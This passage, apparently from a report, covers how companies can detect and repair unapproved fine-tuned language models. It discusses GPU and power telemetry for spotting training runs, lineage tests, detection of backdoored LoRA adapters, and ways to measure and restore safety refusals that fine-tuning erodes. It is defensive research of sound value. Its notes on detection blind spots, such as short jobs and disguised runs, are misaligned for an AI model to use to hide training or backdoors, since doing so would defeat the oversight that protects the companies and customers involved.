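Banks offer the closest precedent for a model inventory. They use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a bad estimate can lose the bank a lot of money. In 2011, two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which set out how US banks should control these models. The agencies expected each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently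 retired. The guidance was not a regulation, but supervisors used it to assess banks.

A well-known failure came a year later. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. According to the bank's own report on the loss, published in January 2013, a new model for measuring the risk of these trades ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is

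(110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%,

and the spreadsheet's result is

(110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved the result every time and made the trades look less risky than they were. The trades themselves lost the money, and the spreadsheet was only one of several failures. The model was also not shadow IT, because the bank's model reviewers had approved it. Listing it in an inventory would not have exposed the error, which could only have been found by checking the formula. Likewise, registering a fine-tuned model does not reveal its flaws if the company never tests it.

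On April 17, 2026, the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now describes a model inventory as "common industry practice" and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the new text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to all banks.

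It also leaves out the two technologies that matter most here. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, and a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, leaving each bank to decide how to control it. Even without the footnote, a model that writes letters would hardly qualify, because the definition covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates". The supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a bank's claims letters would be no better covered than those of the insurer, which these supervisors don't oversee.

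Two parts of the guidance are still worth copying. A bank that customizes a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate the changes, and a company should do much the same after fine-tuning. For a minor model, the bank can simply identify it and watch for changes in how people use it. A similar rule for adapters would let the claims team register its letter-writing model with a short form, but would require a full review if someone later used the model to set premiums.

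The bank rules don't include a method for finding undeclared models. An inventory of this kind lists only what owners and reviewers put into it.

### Which traces a fine-tuned model leaves

The table compares a typical cloud service with fine-tuning on a workstation that the company already owns.

| Trace | Cloud service | Fine-tuning on a workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Every time somebody uses it | One large download, or none if a colleague supplies the file |
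| Payment | A subscription or expense claim, unless the service is free | None, if the graphics card is already there |
| Account | Usually one at the provider, often under a work email address | None needed |
| Files on the machine | Often none | The model's weights, the adapter and the training data |
| Processor use | Very little | Hours of heavy work in training, then bursts when the model runs |
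| Company data | Leaves the company | Stays inside, but somebody has to collect it |

Unsanctioned fine-tuning mostly lacks the three traces that made it possible to count cloud services. Software inventories can also miss it, as Canale and Soulis point out, because they list installed products, and a simple training program can be a script of a few dozen lines.

The download is a real trace but a brief one. At 100 megabits per second, a 15-gigabyte model takes

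(15 × 8,000) / 100 = 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes. A cloud service that a team uses daily gives a network monitor hundreds of chances a year to notice it. The model gives it one, and if the company deletes its logs after 90 days, an investigation in the fourth month will find nothing.

Training is brief as well. The claims team's job needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations by the earlier estimate. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish in 9,600 seconds, or about two hours and 40 minutes. If the company looked at what its machines were running once a week, at a random moment, the chance of catching the job would be

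2.67 / 168 = 1.6%.

Later use of the model also occupies the graphics card, but so do video calls and design software.

Collecting the training data may be easier to notice. The 2,000 letters contain about a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes of text, which is too little to attract attention. But if the document system logs access, someone looking for the pattern could see that one person had opened or exported 2,000 letters in a short time.

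The weights last longest, since the team has to keep them for as long as it uses the model. Fine-tuning is much more like the spreadsheet than the cloud service here, and a file scan is the natural way to look for it. The scan might even work better than it did for spreadsheets, since an office computer can hold thousands of spreadsheets, nearly all of them harmless, but probably holds very few 15-gigabyte files. If the company found the weights, it would still have a harder task than the auditor, because nobody can read a file of weights the way an auditor reads a formula.

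If the team rents processors or uses a hosted service instead, the methods that exposed cloud services should work reasonably well.

Talking to staff can reveal a fine-tuned model wherever it was trained. The Australian managers who learned of home-made document systems did so because the makers wanted to share them, and a claims team that is pleased with its letters may well tell the office next door how it produces them. A manager who asks how the letters got so good, and doesn't punish the team for answering, could find the model before any scan does.

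## Tests of methods for detecting unapproved models and fine-tuning

Researchers can recognize a training run from a graphics card's own readings, and they can usually tell which model another was built from. They have tested these methods on known models and planned runs, but nobody appears to have tried them on real unsanctioned fine-tuning inside a company.

The insurer would want to know whether there is a language model on the claims team's workstation, whether anyone trained it there, and what it came from. A method that answers one of these questions is usually little help with the others.

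### Finding AI programs on office computers

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for unapproved agents. It has no rule for recognizing fine-tuning, but it is the best-documented recent attempt to find undeclared AI software.

Agent Detector scans a computer once an hour. It checks which programs are running, which other programs they started and which online services they connect to. It also looks for installed AI tools, their settings files and the records Windows keeps of recently used programs. It compares what it finds with a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. Since a home-made agent may have no product name, a general rule also flags any program that connects to a language model and has started a command shell, which lets programs give the computer instructions.

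The catalog is necessary because behavior alone is ambiguous. Package installers contact outside servers and start other programs, much as an agent does. To show this ambiguity, Canale and Soulis built pairs of programs that ran the same script with the same timing, but one program in each pair contacted a language model and the other contacted an ordinary service. A detector that ignores which service a program contacts cannot tell the two apart.

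Their test bench had 12 synthetic agents, 9 harmless workloads and 3 AI components, such as a program that contacts a model but can't act on the answer. They ran everything five times on one workstation and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table gives the majority result of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
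|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioral rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Agent Detector also flagged all three AI components. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents, and a scan took about a sixth of a second.

These results are encouraging but flattering, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected two of the program's rules after seeing it fail on this bench, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 28%, the chance of no false alarm in nine trials would still be

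(1 − 0.28)⁹ = 0.05.

In general, a periodic scan sees only what is present when it runs, and the catalog needs constant updating as products change.

The claims team's model is not an agent if it only drafts letters, but the scan might still find it. The catalog covers seven programs for running models locally, including Ollama, and the detector caught the bench's stand-in for a local model server. But the finding would be the same whether the program had loaded the developer's original weights or the team's retrained ones, so an insurer that allows Ollama with an approved model would learn nothing about the adapter.

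When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it opens a window that lists the tool, links to the company's AI policy and gives a contact address. The employee has to acknowledge the notice, but Agent Detector doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use such tools mean well and may not know that a policy exists, and that blocking the tools leads people to use them where the company can't see. Their first point fits the record of shadow IT, in which many employees didn't know they were breaking a rule. The notice reappears after every scan as long as the tool remains, which could become tiresome. Microsoft's security software can also discover some named AI programs on employees' computers, but it doesn't tell the employees.

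Even a detector that reads no prompts or documents collects personal information, because its hourly findings show when each employee works with AI. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume they need a data protection assessment under European law, and they note that French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the works council first. They propose a silent trial that reports only totals to measure how common unapproved agents are. A similar trial could count local models.

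### Recognizing a training run

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes more computation than generating text. A model generates text by passing numbers forward through its layers, while training also requires working backward through them to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much as just reading them. The load also rises and falls in a regular cycle as the program updates the weights.

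Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia graphics cards already provide, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of card, from a laptop card to the largest used in data centers. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, including 42 that trained LoRA adapters. In the rest, the cards ran models to generate output or did other heavy work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

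The researchers trained a classifier on these recordings to label each 30-second stretch as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognizing 98.9% of the training and mislabeling 3.06% of everything else. These figures cover the whole collection, including runs the researchers disguised. On undisguised work, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time, even on a type of card that wasn't in the data it learned from. The overall figures don't separate adapter training from other kinds, and adapters made up only about 5% of the training runs.

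Classifying continuous readings is a serious improvement on occasional checks. By the earlier estimate, a random weekly check would have had a 1.6% chance of catching the claims team's job. If the company had recorded the card's readings continuously, the job's two hours and 40 minutes would have filled 320 stretches of 30 seconds, and the classifier would have had to miss nearly all of them for the job to go undetected.

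False alarms are the harder problem. In the experiments, 62% of the runs were training, so an alarm was usually correct. Training is presumably rare on office computers. If one stretch in 1,000 is training, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.989 × 0.001) / (0.989 × 0.001 + 0.0306 × 0.999) = 0.031,

or about 3%. The insurer could wait for a sustained run of alarms before asking anyone about it. That would help less than one might hope, because a design program that resembles training for 30 seconds will probably go on resembling it all afternoon. A stricter rule would also miss more short jobs.

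An alarm also doesn't reveal what somebody trained. The readings contain no data or weights, which protects privacy. But the insurer can't tell from them whether the model was a language model or a small program that sorts photographs of damaged cars, so someone would have to ask.

### Whether a short adapter run is too small to see

The claims team's job is long enough for a sensor on the card itself. Even a much smaller job would be. The smallest telecom experiment described earlier went through 64 examples five times. If each example had been as long as a claims letter, about 500 tokens, a model with 8 billion weights would have needed

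6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (64 × 5 × 500) = 7.7 × 10¹⁵ operations,

which takes about two and a half minutes on the graphics card assumed before. That is still five stretches of 30 seconds.

Another way to monitor a card is to measure the electric current that feeds it. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast probe around a card's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), compares such measurements with the work an operator says it is doing. It counts a five-second stretch as training only if the stretch contains at least one complete weight update, and it excludes stretches with only part of an update from its detection rates.

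That definition matters for a slow office machine. If the claims team's program processes 16 letters before each update, one update takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (16 × 500) / (5 × 10¹³) = 7.7 seconds,

so no five-second stretch would contain a whole one. The published rates wouldn't apply to this job, and a company would need to use longer stretches.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could reveal a large training run. When thousands of processors train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw follows that rhythm. The test used power readings simulated with a mathematical model, not measurements from a real building. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false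 alarms in 1% of cases.

Small fine-tuning jobs were part of the background in these simulations. Four of them shared 5% of the peak power assigned to AI work, or 1.25% each, and they were present whether or not there was a large training run to find. Ignoring small jobs is sensible because Kimpson and colleagues designed the method for international agreements on frontier training. But a meter on the building therefore can't be expected to detect one person training an adapter, even in the insurer's own data center.

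There appear to be no published error rates for recognizing training from cloud bills. A bill shows what kind of processor somebody rented and for how long. Three hours on one processor could have been spent training an adapter or generating text, so the charge may justify a question but doesn't establish that training took place. The cloud company could run a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's on its own machines, but its customer would learn the result only if the company chose to share it. Training on a hosted fine-tuning service is much easier to detect because it appears in the provider's list of jobs.

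### Working out where a model came from

Suppose a scan of the workstation finds a 15-gigabyte file of weights. The simplest check is to calculate its *hash*, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the developer's release. If they match, the file is the original. If they don't, somebody may have fine-tuned the model, or may only have compressed it or saved it in another format.

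The next step is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. In the Japanese audit of public models, five of the small Llama derivatives were far closer to the safety-trained original than the base model was. For a well-meaning team's model, a small difference from a well-known release may be enough evidence that the model was derived from it.

Disputes over ownership call for stronger proof. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, developed a test for cases in which one company suspects another of building on its model. It needs the weights θ_P of the supposed parent, the weights θ_C of the supposed child, and the weights θ₀ from which the parent's own training began. From these it builds a third model:

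θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

If a weight is 0.40 in the starting model, 0.50 in the parent and 0.53 in the child, it becomes 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.53 = 0.37 in the third model. Fine-tuning raised that weight by 0.03, and the third model lowers it by the same amount from the starting point. The third model therefore represents, in reverse, the knowledge gained or lost in the child. If the two models are parent and child, the knowledge retained in the child, combined with that in the third model, should match the parent's. If they are unrelated, the subtraction produces meaningless weights and the match fails.

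To measure this for language models, the researchers took 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,500 answers per model. A small neural network, trained on known family relationships between models, turned the answers into lists of numbers and scored how well the lists matched.

The test used models that other people had published on Hugging Face. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the method recognized 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated models as descendants. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method that compares weights recognized about 80% of descendants in both families but wrongly accepted 33% of unrelated models for Llama and 21% for Qwen. The collections were small, with 27 Llama and 51 Qwen models.

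The insurer could supply most of what the test needs, since it would hold the suspicious file and could download the likely parents. The starting weights are harder to obtain. Meta's raw release can fill that role for a model fine-tuned from Llama's chat version, but a model fine-tuned directly from the raw release would require the weights from which Meta began, which are not available. Shang and colleagues faced the same problem, so they used other people's fine-tunes as the parents in their Llama tests.

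A company with no idea of the parent would have to try several candidates, and errors would accumulate. With 20 unrelated candidates and a 2% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33,

if the errors are independent. It would be better to use the score to rank the candidates than to accept the first that passes.

A model's lineage is much harder to establish without its weights. Shang and colleagues also tested two older methods that compare how image classifiers label selected images. After substantial fine-tuning, these methods identified only 11% to 22% of descendants, hardly more than the share of unrelated models they misidentified as descendants. Language model outputs contain more information than image classifier outputs, so these results may understate how well lineage can be detected in language models.

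*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a neural network to predict from another model's weights which matrices fine-tuning changed. The network beat the next-best method by five percentage points on a score that counts changed and unchanged matrices equally. This could help show that a merged file contains an adapter's changes, although it wouldn't show what the adapter does.

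### Traces of the training data

A fine-tuned model can also reveal what its maker trained it on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single subject. They fed both versions the same random web text and recorded the *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside a model. For each of the first five tokens they averaged the difference over 10,000 texts:

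δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Here h stands for the activations in the middle layer. When the researchers translated δ into words, the words often showed what the fine-tuning was about, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

The researchers also amplified δ inside the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. When they did this to the financial model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks. Fine-tuning seems to have biased the model slightly toward its specialty on every input, because that bias helped with every training example.

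To test whether this would help an investigator, the team gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Using the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general purpose of 30 of 33 models, or 91%. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did much worse on details. The agent with the results earned a high grade for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

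The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat version it was fine-tuned from. This is useful when an organization isn't sure which version a team downloaded.

The claims team's model is a plausible candidate, since 2,000 letters in one house style are a narrow subject, but the success rate may differ.

Training on fewer examples left weaker traces, and some of these experiments used 40,000 documents. Training on a wide range of conversations left little or no trace, and training on a moderately broad field left traces of intermediate strength. Most of the 33 models were also trained for artificial purposes, such as to treat false facts about baking as true.

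*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for similar evidence in a model's output scores. Before it picks the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the method subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned one's:

Δ = score_tuned − score_original

The method compares a model's token scores before and after fine-tuning across many texts, then ranks the tokens by how much fine-tuning favored them. If the score for "policyholder" after "Dear" rises by three points while a rival word's score stays the same, the odds of "policyholder" against that rival rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. An investigator needs these scores from both models but doesn't have to look inside either one, so the method could work on a shared server that reports them.

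Both approaches need the original model for comparison. *Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much the original can matter in a related task, detecting a *backdoor* (a hidden behavior that a secret phrase switches on). In one test of five models, the method detected the backdoor perfectly in all five when it used the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. When it used only the fine-tuned weights, detection was still perfect for two of the models but no better than chance for another. An inventory that records the exact original of each model would therefore make later investigations more reliable.

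These methods cannot establish whether a particular customer's letter was in the training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tries to recover only the general subject of an adapter's training data from the model alone. It notes that tests for individual training examples are often barely better than chance on large language models. To find out, the insurer's privacy officer would have to locate the team's training files.

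### Adapters from strangers

An employee who downloads an adapter has no training files for anyone to inspect, and the adapter might contain a backdoor. Recent attempts to detect backdoors by examining an adapter's weights have produced opposite results.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple classifier that separates backdoored adapters from clean ones. The classifier uses 20 numbers, five statistics for the change an adapter makes to each of four types of attention matrix. It was 100% accurate on new adapters for three families of small models. The method doesn't require running the models or knowing the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor.

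In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer read a one-page summary of the changes in the weights and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When the same reviewer read a comparison of the two models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, along with one of 48 clean adapters.

The results are compatible because the classifier had learned from labeled examples of backdoored adapters, while the reviewer had only a general summary, part of which covered matrices that these adapters didn't change. A company that screens downloads would be unwise to rely on either kind of weight test alone, since a stranger's backdoor may not resemble the labeled examples. It seems sensible to compare outputs as well.

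These methods can't all be ranked by accuracy. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers had never compared weight-based methods with activation-based ones. *Watch the Weights* measures how often its method catches a triggered backdoor, whereas Minder and colleagues grade a description of what the fine-tuning was for. A model can pass every backdoor test and yet no longer refuse harmful requests, so a separate safety test is needed to detect that change.

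### Records to check against

After detecting a model, an organization needs a record to determine whether anyone approved it. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organizations that adopt it to keep a structured inventory of their AI systems.

An *AI bill of materials* is more detailed and lists the components of one system. For the claims team's model, a useful one would name the original model and its exact version, the adapter, the source of the training letters, the software that runs the model and the person responsible. It should also give a hash for each file. An entry that named only the original model would still look correct after the team replaced the adapter.

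If the record includes hashes, a scan can check each model file against its entry. A file that matches needs no further attention. If the hash differs, somebody may have retrained an approved model since its last test, which a list of names would not reveal. A file with no entry is the most likely sign of unsanctioned fine-tuning, although it could also be an unused download. The comparison cannot detect a model that is missing from both the record and the scan.

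Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, propose filling the inventory automatically. Their software would read the logs that developers already collect about their AI applications through services such as LangSmith and Datadog, and add any missing systems to the inventory. The proposal is mainly conceptual. It would work for a chatbot that a development team launched without telling the compliance office but logged in the usual way. It would miss the claims team's model, which sends no logs to these services.

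### The signals compared

The table sets out what each signal can contribute. The accuracy figures come from different kinds of test and can't be compared directly.

| Signal | What it reveals | Access needed | Tested accuracy | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, connections and settings on a computer (Canale and Soulis) | AI agents and some programs that run local models, but not fine-tuning | Software on each computer, preferably with administrator rights | 12 of 12 synthetic agents found; 0 of 9 harmless workloads flagged | Considerable: builds a timeline of each person's AI use |
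| Graphics card readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | That training is under way, including small jobs | Continuous readings from each card | 98.9% of training recognized; 3.06% of other work mislabeled | Modest: no content, but shows when a machine is busy |
| Current in a card's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | That training is under way | A physical probe on each machine | 97% | Modest, for the same reason |
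| A data center's total power (Kimpson and colleagues) | Large training runs only | One meter on the power supply | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms, in simulations | Very low |
| Cloud bills | That somebody rented processors | The company's billing account | No published figure | Low for company accounts |
| Lineage test (Shang and colleagues) | Which model another came from | Weights of both models, the parent's starting weights and a set of prompts | 97–99% of descendants recognized; 1–2% of unrelated models accepted | Low: uses standard prompts |
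| Differences in activations (Minder and colleagues) | The general subject of narrow training | Weights of the original and the fine-tuned model | General purpose identified for 30 of 33 models | Potentially high: can produce text resembling the training data |
| Comparison of outputs (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*) | A hidden backdoor in an adapter | The ability to run the model with and without the adapter | 41 of 48 backdoored adapters flagged, and 1 of 48 clean ones | Low if the prompts contain no customer data |
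| Inventory or AI bill of materials | What somebody declared and approved | Cooperation from the model's owner | Not a detection method | Low: names an owner and the data sources |

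## Experiments on testing and repairing a fine-tuned model

Once the insurer has found the claims team's model, it has to delete, keep or repair the model. Deleting it is easy, but the team would lose a tool that works and might quietly make another. Laboratory experiments offer some help with the other two options, because they show how to test a fine-tuned model and how well several repairs work. The researchers used models they had trained themselves or taken from public repositories. No published study appears to follow a company that found an unsanctioned model and tried to repair it.

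### Testing before and after

The basic test compares the fine-tuned model with the original. A tester sends both models the same harmful requests, with the same standing instructions and settings, and has the same judge classify the answers. The original is needed as a baseline because no model refuses every harmful request. In the Japanese audit of public models, for example, the safety-trained Llama complied with about 44% of harmful requests, so a 46% compliance rate in a derivative would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had made it less safe.

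The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The insurer would need to add its own cases, such as a request for another customer's medical history, because public lists barely cover such requests. A few open-ended questions unrelated to insurance could help reveal emergent misalignment.

One score from such a test can still mislead. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how far results move when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They ran each combination with five different *random seeds*, numbers that fix a training program's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Saving the model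 after each of five passes through the data gave them

2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 versions.

Another 50 versions came from a control experiment in which Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful compliance rose much less in these versions, which suggests that new content does more damage than the training process itself.

The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca substantially raised harmful compliance in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly with the same settings, Llama answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A test result therefore applies only to the adapter tested, and if the claims team trains again on the same letters, the new adapter needs its own test.

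*Temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, also affected the results. If s(w) is the model's score for a possible next fragment w, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s/T),

where the sum runs over all possible fragments. Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, and refusing scores two points higher than complying. At a temperature of 1, it complies 12% of the time, and at 0.7 about 5% of the time. At zero it always takes the higher score, so it never complies. A tester who used zero would report a perfect refusal, while a team that ran the model at 0.7 would get the harmful answer about once in 18 attempts.

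In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the average for the Llama models was always higher at 0.7 than at zero, but the Mistral models showed no clear effect. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that someone who trained only one Llama model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Even one model at one setting could give very different answers to the same request. Asked to write something cruel about Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama scolded the user in one run and produced racist abuse in another. Refusal counts also don't measure how bad an answer is. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a fine-tuned Llama technically complied by making a dull remark about the economy, while Mistral supplied a list of insults.

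Fraser and colleagues describe both models in these experiments as instruction-tuned, but the download pages they give are for the base versions. If they started from those, the models may have had little safety training to lose.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, and the resulting model was safer on average than the original. According to the job log, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating the finished model before letting the customer use it. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, and the researchers had to drop ten questions. A company that plans to send hundreds of harmful requests to a hosted model would be wise to ask the provider first.

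### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests, and the insurer wants to know whether the fine-tuned one answers 5%. In a test of 100 requests, the original would give two harmful answers on average, and a model with a 5% rate would give five. But a model with a true rate of 5% has about a 12% chance of giving two or fewer, and then the test would show no problem.

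A standard formula gives the number of requests to send to each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For 2% and 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

With SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, the insurer would detect the difference only about two times in three. Since both models get the same requests, the insurer could compare their answers to each one, which would take fewer requests. In the best case, where the fine-tuned model answers every request the original answered plus some it refused, about 260 would be enough.

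Large changes are much easier to detect. By the same formula, about 45 requests can distinguish 2% from 20%, so even an afternoon of testing would probably catch damage on the scale of the worst laboratory results.

Sending a model 100 requests six times each is a poor substitute for sending it 600 different ones. Repetition shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, but a model that reliably refuses all 100 requests may still fail on a subject they don't cover.

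No formula determines what rate the insurer should accept. A rise from 2% to 5% might be tolerable in a model that drafts letters for a clerk to check, but unacceptable in one that can open customer files and send messages by itself.

### Removing harmful training examples

If the test goes badly, one repair is to remove the worst examples from the training data and retrain from the original model. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates what each example would do to the model. An ordinary content filter judges examples by what they contain, so it can miss harmless-looking text that weakens refusals.

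They begin with a number S that shows how inclined the model is to refuse. To get it, they send the model one harmful request and take its score for opening the answer with "I", as in "I can't help with that". From this they subtract its score for opening with "Sure". Each training example x then gets a harm score:

harm score = g(x) · ∇S

The first factor, g(x), is the slope of the error on that example, which also guides ordinary training. The second, ∇S, is the direction of weight change that raises S fastest. Training moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so one step on the example changes S by roughly −η times the harm score. With a harm score of 5 and a learning rate of 0.0001, S falls by about 0.0005. Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so these small changes can add up.

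GradShield first fine-tunes the model normally and tests it. It scores the training examples only if the model fails, then removes the highest-scoring ones, retrains the model and repeats the test.

In the main experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples raised its harmful compliance from 4% to 98%. When GradShield filtered the data, the rate was 1%, and the model summarized dialogues just as well. In another experiment, the 100 added examples looked innocent but weakened refusals, and harmful compliance reached 75%. GradShield again reduced it to 1%, while OpenAI's moderation filter left it at 29% and Meta's Llama Guard at 53%. GradShield did worse when harmful examples made up 90% of the data, leaving the rate at 25% after two rounds of filtering.

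Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass through the data, which Hu, Huang and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead on a typical four-pass job. That figure leaves out the second training run. The claims team's ten-pass job takes two hours and 40 minutes by the earlier estimate, so training, scoring and training again would take

160 + 16 + 160 = 336 minutes,

a little over five and a half hours. An insurer could easily afford that.

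It is less clear that GradShield would help the claims team. In every reported experiment, the researchers mixed in data they knew was harmful. If 2,000 ordinary letters each do a little damage, there may be no small group of bad ones to remove. The method also depends on a reliable safety test, and the researchers exclude backdoors that could pass one.

### Protecting refusals during training

Alssum and colleagues kept all the data and changed the training. They used methods from *continual learning*, the study of how a neural network can learn new tasks without losing the ability to do old ones.

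*Dark experience replay* had the best overall balance of safety and usefulness. It stores a few safety examples along with the scores z that the original model gave to every possible next fragment. Training then tries to keep the following total low:

error on the new task + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here f(x) is the current model's scores on the stored examples, and λ sets how much those examples count. If the original model gave the word "I" a score of 8 and the model in training gives it 5, that word adds 3² = 9 to the squared difference. Training can lower the total only by restoring the old score or by improving on the new task by more than the difference adds to the total.

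The table compares the methods on the 5,000 math problems that had raised harmful compliance to 66%.

| Method | How it tries to protect refusals | Harmful compliance | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | It doesn't | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Dark experience replay | Keeps the original's scores on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Adjusts any step that would raise the error on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
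| Learning without forgetting | Keeps the model's last internal activations close to the original's, using only the new task's data | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and from the new task | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalizes changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Protecting individual weights worked worst, perhaps because refusals depend on the combined effect of many weights. The methods that check the model's behavior on real safety examples did best, but models trained with them solved two or three fewer math problems in every hundred.

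Replay has another drawback, which the table doesn't show. In a harder version of the experiment, where one training example in ten was harmful, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. An insurer would notice this, since its staff have to write about suspicious fires and staged accidents.

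Learning without forgetting is less dependable than replay, though it might look like the better choice for an office. When the share of harmful examples doubled to 20%, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.7% to 55.6% with learning without forgetting, but stayed at 3.5% with replay. On Mistral-7B, learning without forgetting also cut the share of math problems solved from 49.8% to 36.6%, while replay cut it only to 48.2%.

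Replay can work with little safety data. When one in ten fine-tuning examples was harmful, the harmful compliance rate was 3.5% with 50 stored safety examples and 2.3% with 250. Anyone could assemble 50 in a day. An internal fine-tuning service could add them to every job automatically, so teams wouldn't have to know about the problem.

Most of these results come from a model that Alssum and colleagues had safety-trained themselves, so they had the examples that taught it to refuse. A company that downloads a finished chat model doesn't have the developer's examples and would have to use substitutes.

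### Patching a finished model

Both kinds of repair so far require training again with the letters. If the team has deleted them, or if an employee downloaded the adapter from a stranger, the company needs a repair that works on the finished weights. Han and Takahashi designed one, called a safety direction adapter, for the models in their audit.

The researchers start with the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. They send it several thousand harmful and harmless requests and record its activations at the end of each request. In each layer, they average the activations for the harmful requests, subtract the average for the harmless ones, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction v, a list of numbers that represents how the model's internal state for harmful requests differs from its state for harmless ones.

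They then turn that direction into a small change to certain matrices W of the original:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

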